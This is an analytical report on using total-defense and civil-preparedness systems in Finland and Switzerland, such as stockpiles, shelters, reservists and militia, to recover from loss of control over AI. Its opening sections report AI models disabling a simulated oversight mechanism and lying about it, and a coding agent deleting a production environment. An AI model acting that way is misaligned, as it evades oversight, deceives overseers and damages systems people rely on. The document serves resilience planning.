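# Total Defense as a Model for Recovering from Loss of Control over AI

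## What are total defense and loss of control over AI?

Total defense is a policy that gives the armed forces, public authorities, companies, associations and residents tasks in defending their country. Finland, Switzerland, Sweden and Ukraine each have a version of it. Between them, they stockpile supplies, train reservists (civilians whom the state can call up for military or civil duty), build shelters and give local authorities duties for emergencies that halt normal life. These preparations are meant for war, but they are also relevant to what a society would need to have kept in order to recover if the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that run much of it stopped obeying anyone.

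Few authors have connected total defense with loss of control over AI. Writers on total defense mostly consider hostile states, and writers on AI have mostly considered prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, complains that the AI literature hardly addresses what to do after a loss of control. Much of the connection between civil defense and AI must therefore be inferred, which requires clear definitions of the terms from both fields.

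### Total defense and its relatives

Under Swedish law, total defense is the military and civil activity needed to prepare the country for war. *En introduktion till totalförsvar*, from a Swedish county administrative board (Länsstyrelsen), adds that once Sweden is at war, the term covers all the activity society must then carry out. According to *Heightened state of alert*, a page from Sweden's civil defense agency (MCF), the state can call on every resident between 16 and 70, citizen or not, though the duty may simply be to stay in an essential job. Municipalities have to keep elder care, schools and sanitation running.

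Civil defense is the non-military part of total defense. It protects people and keeps essential services going in war. Pursiainen (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Contemporary Total Defence*, traces it to air-raid precautions, shelters and warning systems, to which Cold War governments added plans for mass evacuation in a nuclear war. Later writers extended the term to all hazards, whether or not an enemy causes them. Civil preparedness is a better name for this wider idea, which covers the measures a country takes in advance so that civilian society can cope with any serious crisis, including war.

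Finland's model is comprehensive security, in which authorities, business, organizations and citizens together protect the country's vital functions. These are the activities that have to continue in all conditions, such as leadership, supply, health care and internal security. The English name is slightly misleading. A direct translation of the Finnish *kokonaisturvallisuus* would be "total security", as Pursiainen points out, and outside Finland "comprehensive security" often refers specifically to non-military security. The Finnish model matters for AI because it covers every kind of threat. In principle, a plan built around functions can work against a danger its writers did not foresee.

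Total defense grew out of total war, in which whole societies became targets. Wrange, Bengtsson and Brommesson (2024), in *Resilience through total defence*, credit its Cold War development to the non-aligned states of Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. Norway, a NATO member, had it too. The reasoning was much the same in all these countries. A non-aligned country had no treaty ally to rely on, and a small one could not match a great power's army, but it could make itself hard to attack by giving the whole population a role in its defense.

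After 1990 the threat receded, and governments repurposed their total defense systems or let them lapse. Terry (2024), in the *Journal on Baltic Security*, describes how countries turned total defense toward disaster and crisis relief, with terrorism as a secondary concern after 2001. Latvia and Lithuania had a further reason to move away from national total defense, because their planners came to see it as incompatible with NATO membership, or made obsolete by it.

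Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014 began to reverse this, and the full-scale invasion of 2022 completed the reversal. In December 2015 the Swedish government ordered its agencies to resume total defense planning because the situation abroad had worsened, and admitted that Sweden had done no systematic total defense planning for a long time (Regeringen, 2015). Scholarly interest grew later. Pursiainen counted 65 English-language articles and chapters published between 2000 and 2025 with "total defence" in the title, 50 of them from 2022 or later. The count understates Finland, whose scholars mostly write about comprehensive security. The revived version also faces a less clear threat. *The military-strategic rationality of hybrid warfare* (Ljungkvist, 2024) examines what happens to Swedish total defense when a main threat is hybrid attack, in which it may be unclear whether anyone has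 attacked at all.

The four countries named at the start are useful to compare because their histories differ. In Pursiainen's classification, Finland kept its total defense system, Sweden dismantled its system and rebuilt it, Switzerland gave its system up and is considering whether to start again, and Ukraine started late and had to build its system during a war.

### Losing control of AI

General-purpose AI systems can do a wide variety of tasks. They include the models behind chatbots and software agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In place of that last condition, the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had "no clear path to regaining control".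 The new phrase "extremely costly" allows for a case in which people do regain control, and preparing to recover makes sense in that case.

Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on the distinction between cases where regaining control is impossible and cases where it is extremely costly. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless by definition, and people can only invest beforehand, hoping to move some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly".

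Other definitions require less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and sets no condition on how hard it would be to regain that ability. Researchers still disagree about what the term covers, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 already lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report.

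Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time, while others consider human extinction plausible. Loss of control would require systems that are capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not capable enough, partly because AI agents lost track of longer tasks. That judgment would probably become outdated quickly, since by their own figures the length of task that agents can handle had been doubling about every seven months. Of the three conditions, deployment is the one a society decides for itself, through how critical the services it hands over are, what the systems can access,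 and what they may do without asking.

Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases into two kinds. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against human control. Such a system would probably be misaligned, meaning it would pursue aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can arise by accident. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In more worrying laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, gave false accounts of what they had done.

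Accidental loss of control can occur without any hostile aim. People may depend on AI for so long that they lose survival skills, control of infrastructure, or the ability to agree on switching the systems off. Alternatively, many AI systems may interact too fast for anyone to oversee, for instance by competing for energy or financial liquidity until they drain it. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish between active and passive loss of control, and their chapter on the subject is about the active kind.

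The kind of loss of control matters for planning a recovery. An adversary adapts and may attack whatever reserves people have set aside. An accident, according to Gruetzemacher, stops once someone breaks the coupling between the systems. He allows that the two can overlap. For example, a society that has drifted into dependence on AI has less to fall back on if a hostile system appears later.

### Control as the ability to set and reach goals

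So far "control" has meant control over the AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think this is the wrong starting point. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. Power over things is worth having for what it lets people do. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry despite a great harvest.

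To be in control in this sense, people must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then look again. They also need enough capacity to deal with the disturbances that arise, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. The parts of the organization must not work at cross-purposes.

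Suppose an AI system runs a city's food supply. It reads the stock levels in the shops, works out what each shop needs and dispatches the trucks. One morning its orders stop making sense. The city is in serious trouble even if the system has no goals of its own and has not seized power over anybody, because sensing, deciding and intervening have all failed together. If there are people who can count the shelves, reach the warehouse, drive the trucks and give the order to load them, they can run the supply by hand, though no doubt badly at first. Without such people, the city has lost control of its food supply, even though nobody else has gained control of it.

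Chin and colleagues differ from most of the literature in arguing that people can lose control through disruption alone. Their real cases are modest, but they show how this can happen without an AI system taking charge of anything. In December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment at Amazon Web Services, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. Courts face fake evidence that is easy to generate but hard to check.

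Their account of the *Titanic* shows why the outcome then depends on people's own capacity. The ship could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but five flooded and the crew lost control of it. The larger goal was to bring the passengers safely to New York, and with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most of them would probably still have arrived, though later. Lifeboats let people pursue that goal without relying on the ship, even though they do nothing to save it.

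The drawback of Chin and colleagues' definition is its breadth. Even a broken thermostat counts as a loss of control, and they accept that such losses "have existed for a long time". They deal with this by asking in each case who has lost control, and at what level of goal. The definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more useful for deciding whether a country faces an emergency, and the term "loss of control over AI" is best reserved for that sense. Chin and colleagues offer a better starting point for deciding what the country should prepare beforehand. They also concede that in an extreme scenario, AI systems could cause more disturbance than any human arrangement can absorb.

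### The four parts of independent human capacity

Independent human capacity is what a society needs to keep its vital functions going without the AI systems it normally uses. It has four parts: skilled people, material stocks and equipment, means of communication, and authority to act. Neither Chin and colleagues nor Gruetzemacher gives this list, which follows from asking what the people in the food example would need to take over. It matches fairly well what total defense countries try to maintain. NATO's seven baseline requirements, as Wrange and colleagues list them, are continuity of government, energy, the handling of uncontrolled movements of people, food and water, care for mass casualties, communications, and transport. Most of those are services that must survive, whereas the four parts are what people need to run any of them.

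People with skills come first because skills fade without anyone deciding to give them up. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumors unaided had dropped by 6 percent three months after they began working with AI support. The loss can also appear within a single session. In randomized trials reported by Chin and colleagues, experimenters gave people an AI assistant and then withdrew it without warning. Those people solved 57 percent of fraction problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. These are small tasks and short periods, and nobody knows how large the effect would be in a power-grid control room after ten years. Companies that rely too heavily on AI can sometimes recover by hiring. Klarna, a payments company, let an AI system take over much of its customer service, found that quality suffered, and went back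 to hiring, which was possible because people outside the firm still had the skills. If a whole country lost those skills, it could recruit only from abroad, if at all.

Material stocks include food, fuel, medicines, spare parts and equipment that people can operate by hand. They are part of what civil defense planners call security of supply, the ability to keep essential goods and services available when trade or production fails. Gruetzemacher names food, pharmaceuticals and backup power as priorities, partly because shutting down an out-of-control AI system may also mean shutting down infrastructure that people rely on. A stock only gives people time, so its value depends on what they manage to do before it runs out.

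Without means of communication, people can neither find out what has happened nor act together. Chin and colleagues go further, arguing that a failure that knocks out communications or transport can keep a government from meeting, and that a government that cannot meet cannot set goals at all.

Authority to act means that particular people may lawfully make decisions when the usual system gives no answer or a wrong one, and that they know they may. The Swedish duty to serve is authority of this sort, which legislators settled in advance. But legal authority can exist without the preparation needed to use it. When Sweden resumed planning in 2015, much of the old body of rules was still in force, although planning and other active preparation had long since stopped. People can also fail to use the authority they have, even when the system is working. In an experiment with 2,784 participants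 that Bengio and colleagues describe, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An official who has the right to overrule a system but never does so may not manage to overrule it in a crisis.

Each of the four parts is of little use on its own. Fuel needs a driver, the driver needs to know where to go, and someone must have the authority to send him. The parts must also actually be independent, which is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. Backups that share a weakness can all fail at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. Chin and colleagues cite figures for 2025 showing that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. A hospital and its emergency supplier could easily be relying on the same model without either of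 them knowing.

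## How does Finland prepare to keep society running?

Finland kept its total defense system after the Cold War, so it is the best example of what decades of steady upkeep produce. The current plan is the Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025), the fifth in a series that began in 2003. It sets out who already does what, whether by law, by contract or as volunteers, and creates no new duties. A hospital manager and a shipping company can each use it to see where they fit in.

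### Seven functions and 56 tasks

The strategy covers seven vital functions: leadership; international and EU activities; defense capability; internal security; economy, infrastructure and security of supply; the functional capacity of the population and services; and psychological resilience. "Functional capacity" includes health care, social security and education, which keep people able to cope and work. Psychological resilience is the ability of people and communities to withstand the strain of a crisis and recover from it. Libraries, parishes, youth work and sports clubs come under this function.

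Finland's ministries divide 56 strategic tasks among themselves. When several ministries share a task, the first one named coordinates the others and reports on the work. The economy, infrastructure and security of supply account for 20 of the tasks, internal security for 16, and defense capability for only two. For water supply, for example, the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry handles general organization, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health handles the quality of household water, and the Ministry of the Environment handles wastewater. Every water utility also has to keep an up-to-date plan for disruptions and carry it out when one occurs.

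In a crisis, each authority keeps its normal duties and the others support it, with no single crisis commander in charge of the ministries. The Security Committee, a permanent body that prepared the strategy, helps the government and ministries coordinate and can advise them in an emergency, but it does not take command. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates the government's overall handling of a disruption, and its Situation Centre gathers reports around the clock. The country's leaders receive an annual Security Report for Society on how far the plans have been carried out.

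The advantage of this arrangement is that people do roughly the same work in a crisis as they do every day, with colleagues they already know. But when a failure hits many sectors at once, it is not obvious who is responsible for dealing with it. The Finnish Government seems aware of this problem, since it calls for special attention to clear leadership and has started a project on how central government manages security.

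The 2017 version of the strategy was mostly about cooperating by sharing information, planning together and holding exercises. The 2025 version also covers how people respond once a threat has become real. It distinguishes disruptions from crises. Disruptions, such as short power cuts, happen often, do limited damage and can usually be handled with a ready-made plan. Crises, such as wars and pandemics, are rare, threaten society as a whole and can seldom be resolved with ready-made plans alone. The government accepts that it cannot prepare for each situation separately, so it emphasizes general resilience that people can use for whatever purpose is needed. Loss of control over AI would almost certainly be a crisis in this sense, because nobody has a tested plan for it.

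The other change is the prominence of the individual, whom the strategy's diagram places in the middle of the seven functions. Residents have a right to security but also a responsibility to contribute to it as far as they are able, beginning at home. The authorities recommend that every household be able to manage for 72 hours without help. In a survey reported in the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Overall situational picture of security of supply 16 December 2025* (2025), 54 percent of people said that their household met the recommendation. Yet around a third of those who considered themselves well prepared had made no provision for a long power outage or a break in the water supply. The authorities are revising the recommendation and plan to publish the new one in February 2027.

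### The supply agency, its fund and the stocks

The National Emergency Supply Agency, under the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, looks after Finland's security of supply. It has just over 100 employees, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. It goes back to a board of economic defense in the 1950s and, in spirit, to the wartime economy committees of the 1920s. On 1 April 2026, a new Security of Supply Act turned it into a regular government agency under a director general, with a steering group drawn from several ministries.

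The state budget pays for the agency's running costs, about €25 million a year. The National Emergency Supply Fund pays for the stocks and other practical measures, and has its own income from a fee that consumers pay mainly through their electricity use. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* puts the revenue from this fee at about €66 million for 2026, or roughly €12 per resident, rising to about €92 million in 2027 under the new Act. Because the money goes straight to the fund, the government does not have to weigh stockpiles against schools and pensions in every budget. The fund's balance is about €2 billion, but most of that is held as stockpiles and cannot be spent quickly. If the agency needs cash, the government can allow it to borrow up to €600 million.

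Finland has two main kinds of stock. The state owns emergency stocks, which the agency manages. The law also requires companies to hold compulsory stocks of certain goods, including imported fuels and some medicines (Switzerland relies more heavily on compulsory stocks). The Nordic Labour Journal reports that the reserves hold nine months' worth of grain and five months' worth of oil products. Most of the warehouses are privately owned, and their locations are secret.

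Finland's energy reserves go beyond oil. In a National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) presentation, officials list stocks of fuel peat, the Meri-Pori coal plant and a floating terminal for liquefied natural gas among the agency's measures. Some of these measures conflict with Finland's climate policy. In the agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*, sustainability specialist Mathilda Kurki acknowledges that in an emergency the country may have to burn peat and fossil fuels that it is otherwise trying to give up.

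Having months of supplies is less reassuring than it sounds, because grain has to reach a mill and then a bakery, and oil products have to reach a pump that still works when the electricity is off. The agency has begun to work on this problem. In a project with grocery chains, it is planning a network of shops and fuel stations that would stay open through disruptions, with emergency generators for the fuel supply, and is testing the idea in the Kymenlaakso region in 2026. It is also looking for ways to turn seawater into household water. Visits to Ukraine have led it to think less about bulk goods and more about spare parts and the people who can fit them, because a country that cannot prevent all damage needs to repair it quickly.

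### How companies plan together

Private companies own most of Finland's critical infrastructure, so the state cannot prepare alone. Companies, authorities and trade associations work together in the National Emergency Supply Organisation, a network divided into sectors, which contain pools. Each pool brings together the important firms in one industry, such as sea transport, air transport, insurance, water, waste or construction. The members identify which firms the country could not do without, keep that information up to date, and hold training and exercises.

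Taking part is mostly voluntary. The agency signs a contract with an industry's trade association, but according to the Finnish Government the contract places no legally binding duty on any individual company. Separate laws require some firms to prepare, notably banks, insurers, telecom operators and those that must hold stockpiles. For many manufacturers, though, preparing is a business decision. Competition law also limits how much information rivals may share, a problem that a 2025 study of the network examined.

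In return, the agency gave critical firms a confidential scenario of how military force might be used against Finland. It later released a version to all businesses so that a port and a power company, for example, would plan for the same scenario. In 2025 the logistics firms and the fuel pool held their first joint exercise with the Finnish Defence Forces, on how to supply allied troops arriving in the country.

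The results are mixed. In the National Emergency Supply Agency's own surveys, members show strong commitment and would like more exercises. But when the agency had interviewers assess the cyber defenses of 140 critical companies in 2025, it found the defenses no better than in 2022, although cybercrime had grown since. Voluntary cooperation evidently gets companies to take part, but it is less certain to make them spend money on a weakness that has not yet hurt them.

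The 2025 study also led the agency to set up a sixth sector, Digital Society, alongside those for food, energy, finance, industry and health care. It combines four new pools for digital supply with the existing Media Pool, and was due to begin work during 2026. Digital services previously had no sector of their own, even though all the other sectors had come to depend on them.

### Reservists, shelters and people who know each other

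Military service is compulsory for Finnish men and voluntary for women. Conscripts join the reserve after their service. The Finnish Defence Forces give their wartime strength as 280,000, drawn from a reserve of about 870,000 in a country of 5.6 million people. In 2025 the government moved to raise the upper age limit for reservists to 65, which would bring the reserve to about a million by 2031.

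The country has fewer extra workers than these numbers suggest, because a reservist may also be a nurse or a grid engineer. The state therefore lets critical employers reserve key staff in advance, and the military leaves those people in their jobs. The Defence Forces, in turn, rely on civilian hospitals for medical care. If AI systems failed without an invasion, the army would need fewer of its reservists, so more of them could help with civilian work. They would be disciplined and have some practice working in the field, but few would know how to run a water plant.

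The government has stronger powers over civilian labor for emergencies. Under the Emergency Powers Act, it can place people in jobs, restrict their right to resign and, in extreme cases, impose a general obligation to work. The employment ministry can set up a register for this purpose. These powers would matter if a sector had to replace automated work with human work quickly, but they can only reassign people who already have the necessary skills.

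Finland's Rescue Act requires a shelter in any new residential or office building of at least 1,200 square meters, and in any new industrial or storage building of at least 1,500 square meters. The Ministry of the Interior counts about 50,500 shelters with room for some 4.8 million people. Most are in private buildings, and their owners put them to everyday use in peacetime. Coverage is much better in cities than in the countryside, where few buildings are large enough for the rule to apply. By adding a modest cost to each large building for decades, the rule has produced a shelter network that no government could build once a crisis had begun. Shelters would not help a hospital whose software has failed, but this method of preparing gradually is relevant to recovering from loss of control over AI.

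Finland also helps its leaders get to know one another. Since 1961 the military has invited members of parliament, company executives, editors, union leaders and senior officials to national defense courses, which last about three and a half weeks. Regional authorities hold shorter ones for local leaders. Participants study the country's defense and work through crises together. The benefits are hard to measure, but a manager who has spent weeks with the head of a power company knows whom to call and would recognize their voice. Recognizing the voice may matter more when AI can imitate people.

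Associations supply much of the labor that the state does not employ. Contract fire brigades are essential in thinly populated areas. The Finnish Red Cross runs the only blood service in the country, the Finnish Lifeboat Institution helps with rescue at sea, and the National Defence Training Association trains reservists and other volunteers. The Lutheran parishes look after cemeteries and must be able to bury the dead in any conditions. The Finnish Government notes that associations also find work for people who turn up to help without belonging to any organization. Their independence is useful because it lets a village fire brigade, for example, respond to a fire without waiting for instructions from a ministry.

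### From an oil warning to the release of stocks

The 2026 war in the Middle East shows how a fuel crisis begins. About a fifth of the world's oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz. On 7 April, the National Emergency Supply Agency told the public that Finland had no fuel shortage (*NESA is actively following the situation in the Middle East*, 2026). It said that Finland's crude oil came from the North Sea, the Neste refinery in Porvoo could make more fuel than the country needed, and the stocks held at least five months' supply.

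Companies are the first to notice warning signs of this kind, such as late deliveries or customers buying more than usual. The agency's analysts compile these reports into a regular assessment. In December 2025, for example, they recorded temporary shortages at filling stations after problems at the Teboil chain sent its customers elsewhere, but concluded that the country's supply was not at risk. Ministries and their agencies must also inform the Government Situation Centre of serious disruptions. At this stage, the agency and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment decide little more than how closely to watch the situation and what to tell the public.

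If supplies tighten, companies act next. Importers look for other sellers, and the refinery adjusts what it produces. The government prefers to leave matters to the market for as long as it can, and firms and officials use the energy pools to agree on what to do. Stocks do not protect anyone from higher prices. The National Emergency Supply Agency explained in *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain because of the war* that prices rose in Finland too, because the international market sets the price of crude. Electricity was a smaller worry, since Finland generates most of it without fossil fuels.

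If a real shortage follows, the state can release fuel from its reserves. The economic ministry is responsible for energy supply and the agency manages the state's reserves, but the strategy does not specify who orders a release. In 2020 the health ministry ordered the release of medical supplies, so the economic ministry or the government as a whole would presumably make the decision for fuel. Companies then pump, load and transport it.

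Rationing is the last resort and needs emergency powers. The government and the President together declare a state of emergency. The government issues a decree activating particular powers, and Parliament decides whether the decree stands. Officials can then direct imports and exports, limit how industry uses raw materials, and reserve electricity for essential purposes.

This sequence suits a shortage that develops over weeks, because each group has time to read the reports and consult the next. An AI failure in fuel distribution could halt deliveries within hours, even with full tanks, and the first reports might be wrong. Finland's reliance on one refinery is a weak point in either case, because its crude oil stocks would be of little use without it.

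### The masks of 2020

In the spring of 2020, as Covid-19 spread and countries competed for protective equipment, the health ministry ordered the agency to send masks and other supplies from the emergency stocks to hospitals. Finland had not drawn on its medical reserve since the Second World War. Some of the masks were years old, but they were available when hospitals in other countries were running out.

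The agency ran into trouble when it tried to buy more masks. In a frantic market, it agreed to purchases worth about €10 million through two Finnish intermediaries, neither an established medical supplier. A shipment from China arrived in Helsinki in early April to some publicity, but tests almost immediately showed that the masks did not meet the standard for hospital use. The agency's chief executive, Tomi Lounema, resigned within days.

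The reserve had therefore given the country time, as intended, but officials used part of that time badly. They knew how to store goods for decades but had much less practice buying them in a crisis, when sellers wanted payment in advance and nobody could inspect the factory. A society that had lost control of its AI systems would have to buy goods under similar conditions, and might also face forged certificates and invented suppliers.

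The National Emergency Supply Agency soon got a new head and began ordering masks from Finnish manufacturers, which made it less dependent on distant sellers. Other changes took years, and it is difficult to say how much the masks contributed to them. The Finnish Government concluded that the pandemic and later disruptions had shown that its general model was sound but could be improved in places. The pandemic also convinced it that a crisis other than war could cut off construction materials, and that recovery from a long crisis needs its own planning. The agency expects the 2026 reform to strengthen its structure and finances and clarify its responsibilities, though these aims may be unrelated to the masks.

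There is better evidence that the agency can now move the goods it already holds. In a September 2025 exercise, its staff met a 12-hour deadline to prepare medicines and medical supplies for shipment to Norway. The exercise did not test whether they could replace those goods from suppliers they had never met.

### What the plans contain about AI

The 151-page strategy mentions artificial intelligence once, as a way to improve environmental monitoring. None of its 56 tasks deals with AI systems failing or acting against their users. The closest task is cybersecurity, which the Ministry of Transport and Communications coordinates, and it deals with attacks and technical faults.

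The Finnish Government is much more thorough on digital dependence in general. It describes financial services as completely dependent on telecommunications and information systems, and on the electricity that powers them. The Bank of Finland and the Financial Stability Authority therefore maintain a backup system for everyday payments. The government has two banks for its own payments and a contract with an emergency bank. If people cannot access their money in an emergency, the Social Insurance Institution is to pay them benefits so they can buy necessities.

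Many of these backups are digital too. If a hospital's local records fail, for example, staff are to rely more on the national patient record service. Electricity companies are making their networks more reliable partly by automating them further, although the government notes that automated control systems can be exposed to cyber threats. These measures are reasonable protection against a storm or a broken server, but they would help less against a fault in software that the main system and its backup share.

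The National Emergency Supply Agency is more direct about AI. In its review for 2025, Director General Janne Känkänen writes that society depends increasingly on data, networks, AI and automated systems, and that this makes it more vulnerable as well as more efficient. Topi Manner, who runs the telecom operator Elisa and chairs the council that oversees the company network, is more hopeful and expects AI to help predict and manage disruptions. Both could be right, but if the agency and the companies come to rely on AI to manage disruptions, they will have to manage an AI failure without one of their main tools.

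The strategy's omission of AI matters less than it might seem, because the Finns plan to keep vital functions running whatever disrupts them. A water utility must keep the water running whatever stopped the pumps, and fuel, generators and the fire brigade are useful in any case. But a plan that does not mention AI gives nobody a reason to find out which vital functions already depend on AI, or to count the people who could still do the work by hand. At present, each utility, hospital and company decides for itself whether to do this.

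## What do Switzerland's militia, shelters and stocks provide?

Switzerland divides its preparations among more people and institutions than Finland does. Citizens serve part-time, house owners maintain shelters in their cellars, private companies own the emergency stocks, and the 26 cantons (federal states) lead most disaster response. Switzerland stopped coordinating total defense as a single policy after the Cold War, but its parts survived because federal law still required them, although some are now in poor repair.

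### Part-time soldiers

In a militia system, citizens carry out most public tasks part-time, above all defense. Every Swiss man must do military service or civil protection duty, according to *Civic Duty Initiative*, a page from the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government. Conscientious objectors do a longer civilian service, often in care homes or hospitals. Men who do no service pay a tax, and women may volunteer.

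A Swiss soldier usually trains as a recruit for about 18 weeks, goes back to his civilian job, and then returns for six refresher courses of about three weeks each over the following years. Between courses he normally keeps his rifle at home, though the army stopped sending ammunition home with it in the late 2000s. The refresher courses matter more than the rifles for keeping a society running, because they bring the same people back to the same unit often enough to remember their duties and one another.

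The Swiss army enrolls 140,000 people so that it can field 100,000. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, explained in a report to parliament that some members will always be unable to report when called. Finland has a much smaller population but plans for a wartime force twice the size of the Swiss enrollment. On 1 March 2025 the Swiss army had about 146,700 members, according to StratPost's *Neutral Swiss to Revise Security Strategy as Threats Grow*. A draft parliamentary ordinance would let the Federal Council exceed the army's legal strength for up to five years. Yet the Council doubts that the army can maintain 140,000 members in the medium term, because so many soldiers leave early.

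Enrollment also doesn't guarantee readiness. In June 2026, Defense Minister Martin Pfister said the army needed reorienting so that it could again be ready for deployment (Swissinfo, *Swiss armed forces to refocus on defence*).

Many of those who leave the army early go to civilian service. Since 2009, applicants have not had to convince a committee of their conscientious objection. They show it by accepting one and a half times as many days as they still owed the army. A soldier with 40 days left could therefore exchange them for 60 days in a care home, which the army sees as a drawback. The Federal Council's *Amendment to the Civilian Service Act* sets a minimum of 150 days for everyone who switches. Military societies had campaigned for such a change. Their federation, VMG, called the 7,211 admissions in 2025 an untenable record and a danger to social cohesion in *Neuer Negativ-Rekord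 mit 7‘211 Zivi-Zulassungen 2025* (2026).

Voters approved the amendment on 14 June 2026 with 52.5 percent in favor, according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026). The right and much of the center-right supported it, while the Socialists and Greens thought it punished conscientious objectors, according to Le News' *Swiss vote to restrict civilian service alternative for young men* (2026).

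VMG treats each man who switches as a loss. He is a loss to the army, but less clearly one to a society trying to get through a failure of its AI systems. A hospital whose scheduling software has stopped may have more use for a man who has spent five months washing and feeding patients than for one who spent them in the infantry.

### The civil protection service

Men who are fit enough but not liable for military or civilian service must join the civil protection service. The Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über den Bevölkerungsschutz und den Zivilschutz* (2019), the federal civil protection act, makes the service one of five partners in an emergency, alongside the police, the fire services, the health services and the technical services that supply essentials such as water and power. The civil protection service rescues people, looks after those who need shelter, protects cultural property,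 and supports the local command staffs and the other four partners. It can also do repair work after a disaster. *Civil protection organisation CPO*, a page from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP, or BABS in German), adds that the service can use public buildings, shelters or army premises to house people who have lost their homes.

The civil protection service is the closest thing Switzerland has to a reserve of people for civilian breakdowns, and it is shrinking. BABS's *Jahresbericht ZSA 2025* reports that it had 76,067 members in 2020 and 59,815 in 2024. A later BABS factsheet, *BZG-Revision (Alimentierung Teil 1)* (2026), gives a figure of about 57,000 on 1 January 2025, against a target of 72,000. With some 4,500 recruits a year, the service would fall to about 50,000 by 2030.

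In *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung*, the defense ministry (VBS) gives two main reasons for the decline. Civil protection members now serve for fewer years. The army, which chooses recruits first, has also become less strict about fitness, so it takes many men who would previously have failed its medical examination and gone into civil protection. If the decline continues, the ministry expects civil protection to become less able to keep operating through long emergencies such as the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government called it up nationwide.

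Parliament has responded by requiring more people to serve. Since January 2026 the duty has extended to the age of 40, Swissinfo reports. From January 2027, men who leave the army by the age of 25 without finishing recruit school will have to serve in civil protection, as will trained soldiers who become unfit with at least 80 days of service left. A canton with too few people will be able to take some from a canton with too many, though VBS says it would not, for example, send a French speaker who lives and works in Geneva to Zurich. If that is not enough, the authorities can order men in civilian service to do part of it in civil protection.

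These measures should raise the number of members but do little to increase how much each one practices. BABS counted 399,221 days of service in 2024, or fewer than seven days per person. That is probably enough to learn how to set up an emergency dormitory or run a pump, but not how to operate a waterworks by hand.

### The vote on service for everyone

On 30 November 2025, Switzerland voted on a more radical answer to the shortage, the "civic duty" initiative. It would have required all Swiss citizens, women included, to serve in the army, in civil protection or in an equivalent service to the community or the environment. It was meant to guarantee that the army and civil protection had enough people.

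The initiative's supporters argued that the militia could last only if everyone shared in it. Noémie Roten, who chaired the committee behind the initiative, said in a statement from Service Citoyen (2025) that rejecting the proposal meant rejecting a country in which everyone takes responsibility. The proposal also used a broader idea of security that included care work, food supply and climate protection. Some supporters spoke of "true equality" between men and women, according to News Central TV's *Swiss Reject Mandatory Service, Wealth Tax*.

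The government opposed it mainly because of the cost. It expected the number of recruits to double, to more than the army and civil protection could have used, and the costs to the federation, the cantons and the economy to rise in proportion. The objection is serious because recruits, like Finland's reservists, may be needed in their ordinary jobs.

More than 84 percent voted no, and no canton came close to approving the initiative (Keaten, 2025). *No municipality said yes* (Marjanović, 2025) reports that no municipality approved it either and that only two initiatives in Swiss history had done worse. Seven months later, a narrow majority made it harder to leave the army, so the result does not show that the Swiss had tired of service as such. But it did rule out, for now, the proposal that came closest to what an AI failure would require. Such a failure would create a shortage of people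 who can care for patients, distribute food and keep records by hand, and a general service could have trained some of them in peacetime.

### A shelter place for every resident

Since the 1960s, Swiss policy has been that every resident should have a place in a shelter near home. The shelter must be within 30 minutes' walk, or 60 in the mountains. FOCP's *Shelters for the population* counts about 370,000 private and public shelters, and the office puts their capacity at around nine million people, slightly more than the population. Coverage is uneven, at 107 percent in the canton of Bern but 76 percent in Geneva, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running*.

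Property owners build or fund many of Switzerland's shelters. If a municipality has too few shelter places, anyone who puts up a large enough residential building must include a shelter, equip it and maintain it. If there are already enough places, or a shelter is not practical, the owner instead pays 1,400 francs for each place not built. Municipalities use these fees to build public shelters, often under schools, and to renovate old ones. In peacetime, owners may use a shelter as a cellar or playroom if they do not alter the walls, armored doors or ventilation. The authorities inspect shelters at least every ten years. If war threatens, the owner has five days to clear out the shelter and set up bunk beds and dry toilets.

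BABS estimates that the whole shelter network cost about 12 billion francs over six decades, or roughly 1,300 francs per place. Finland's building rule has worked much the same way, but the Swiss rule has reached a far larger share of the population.

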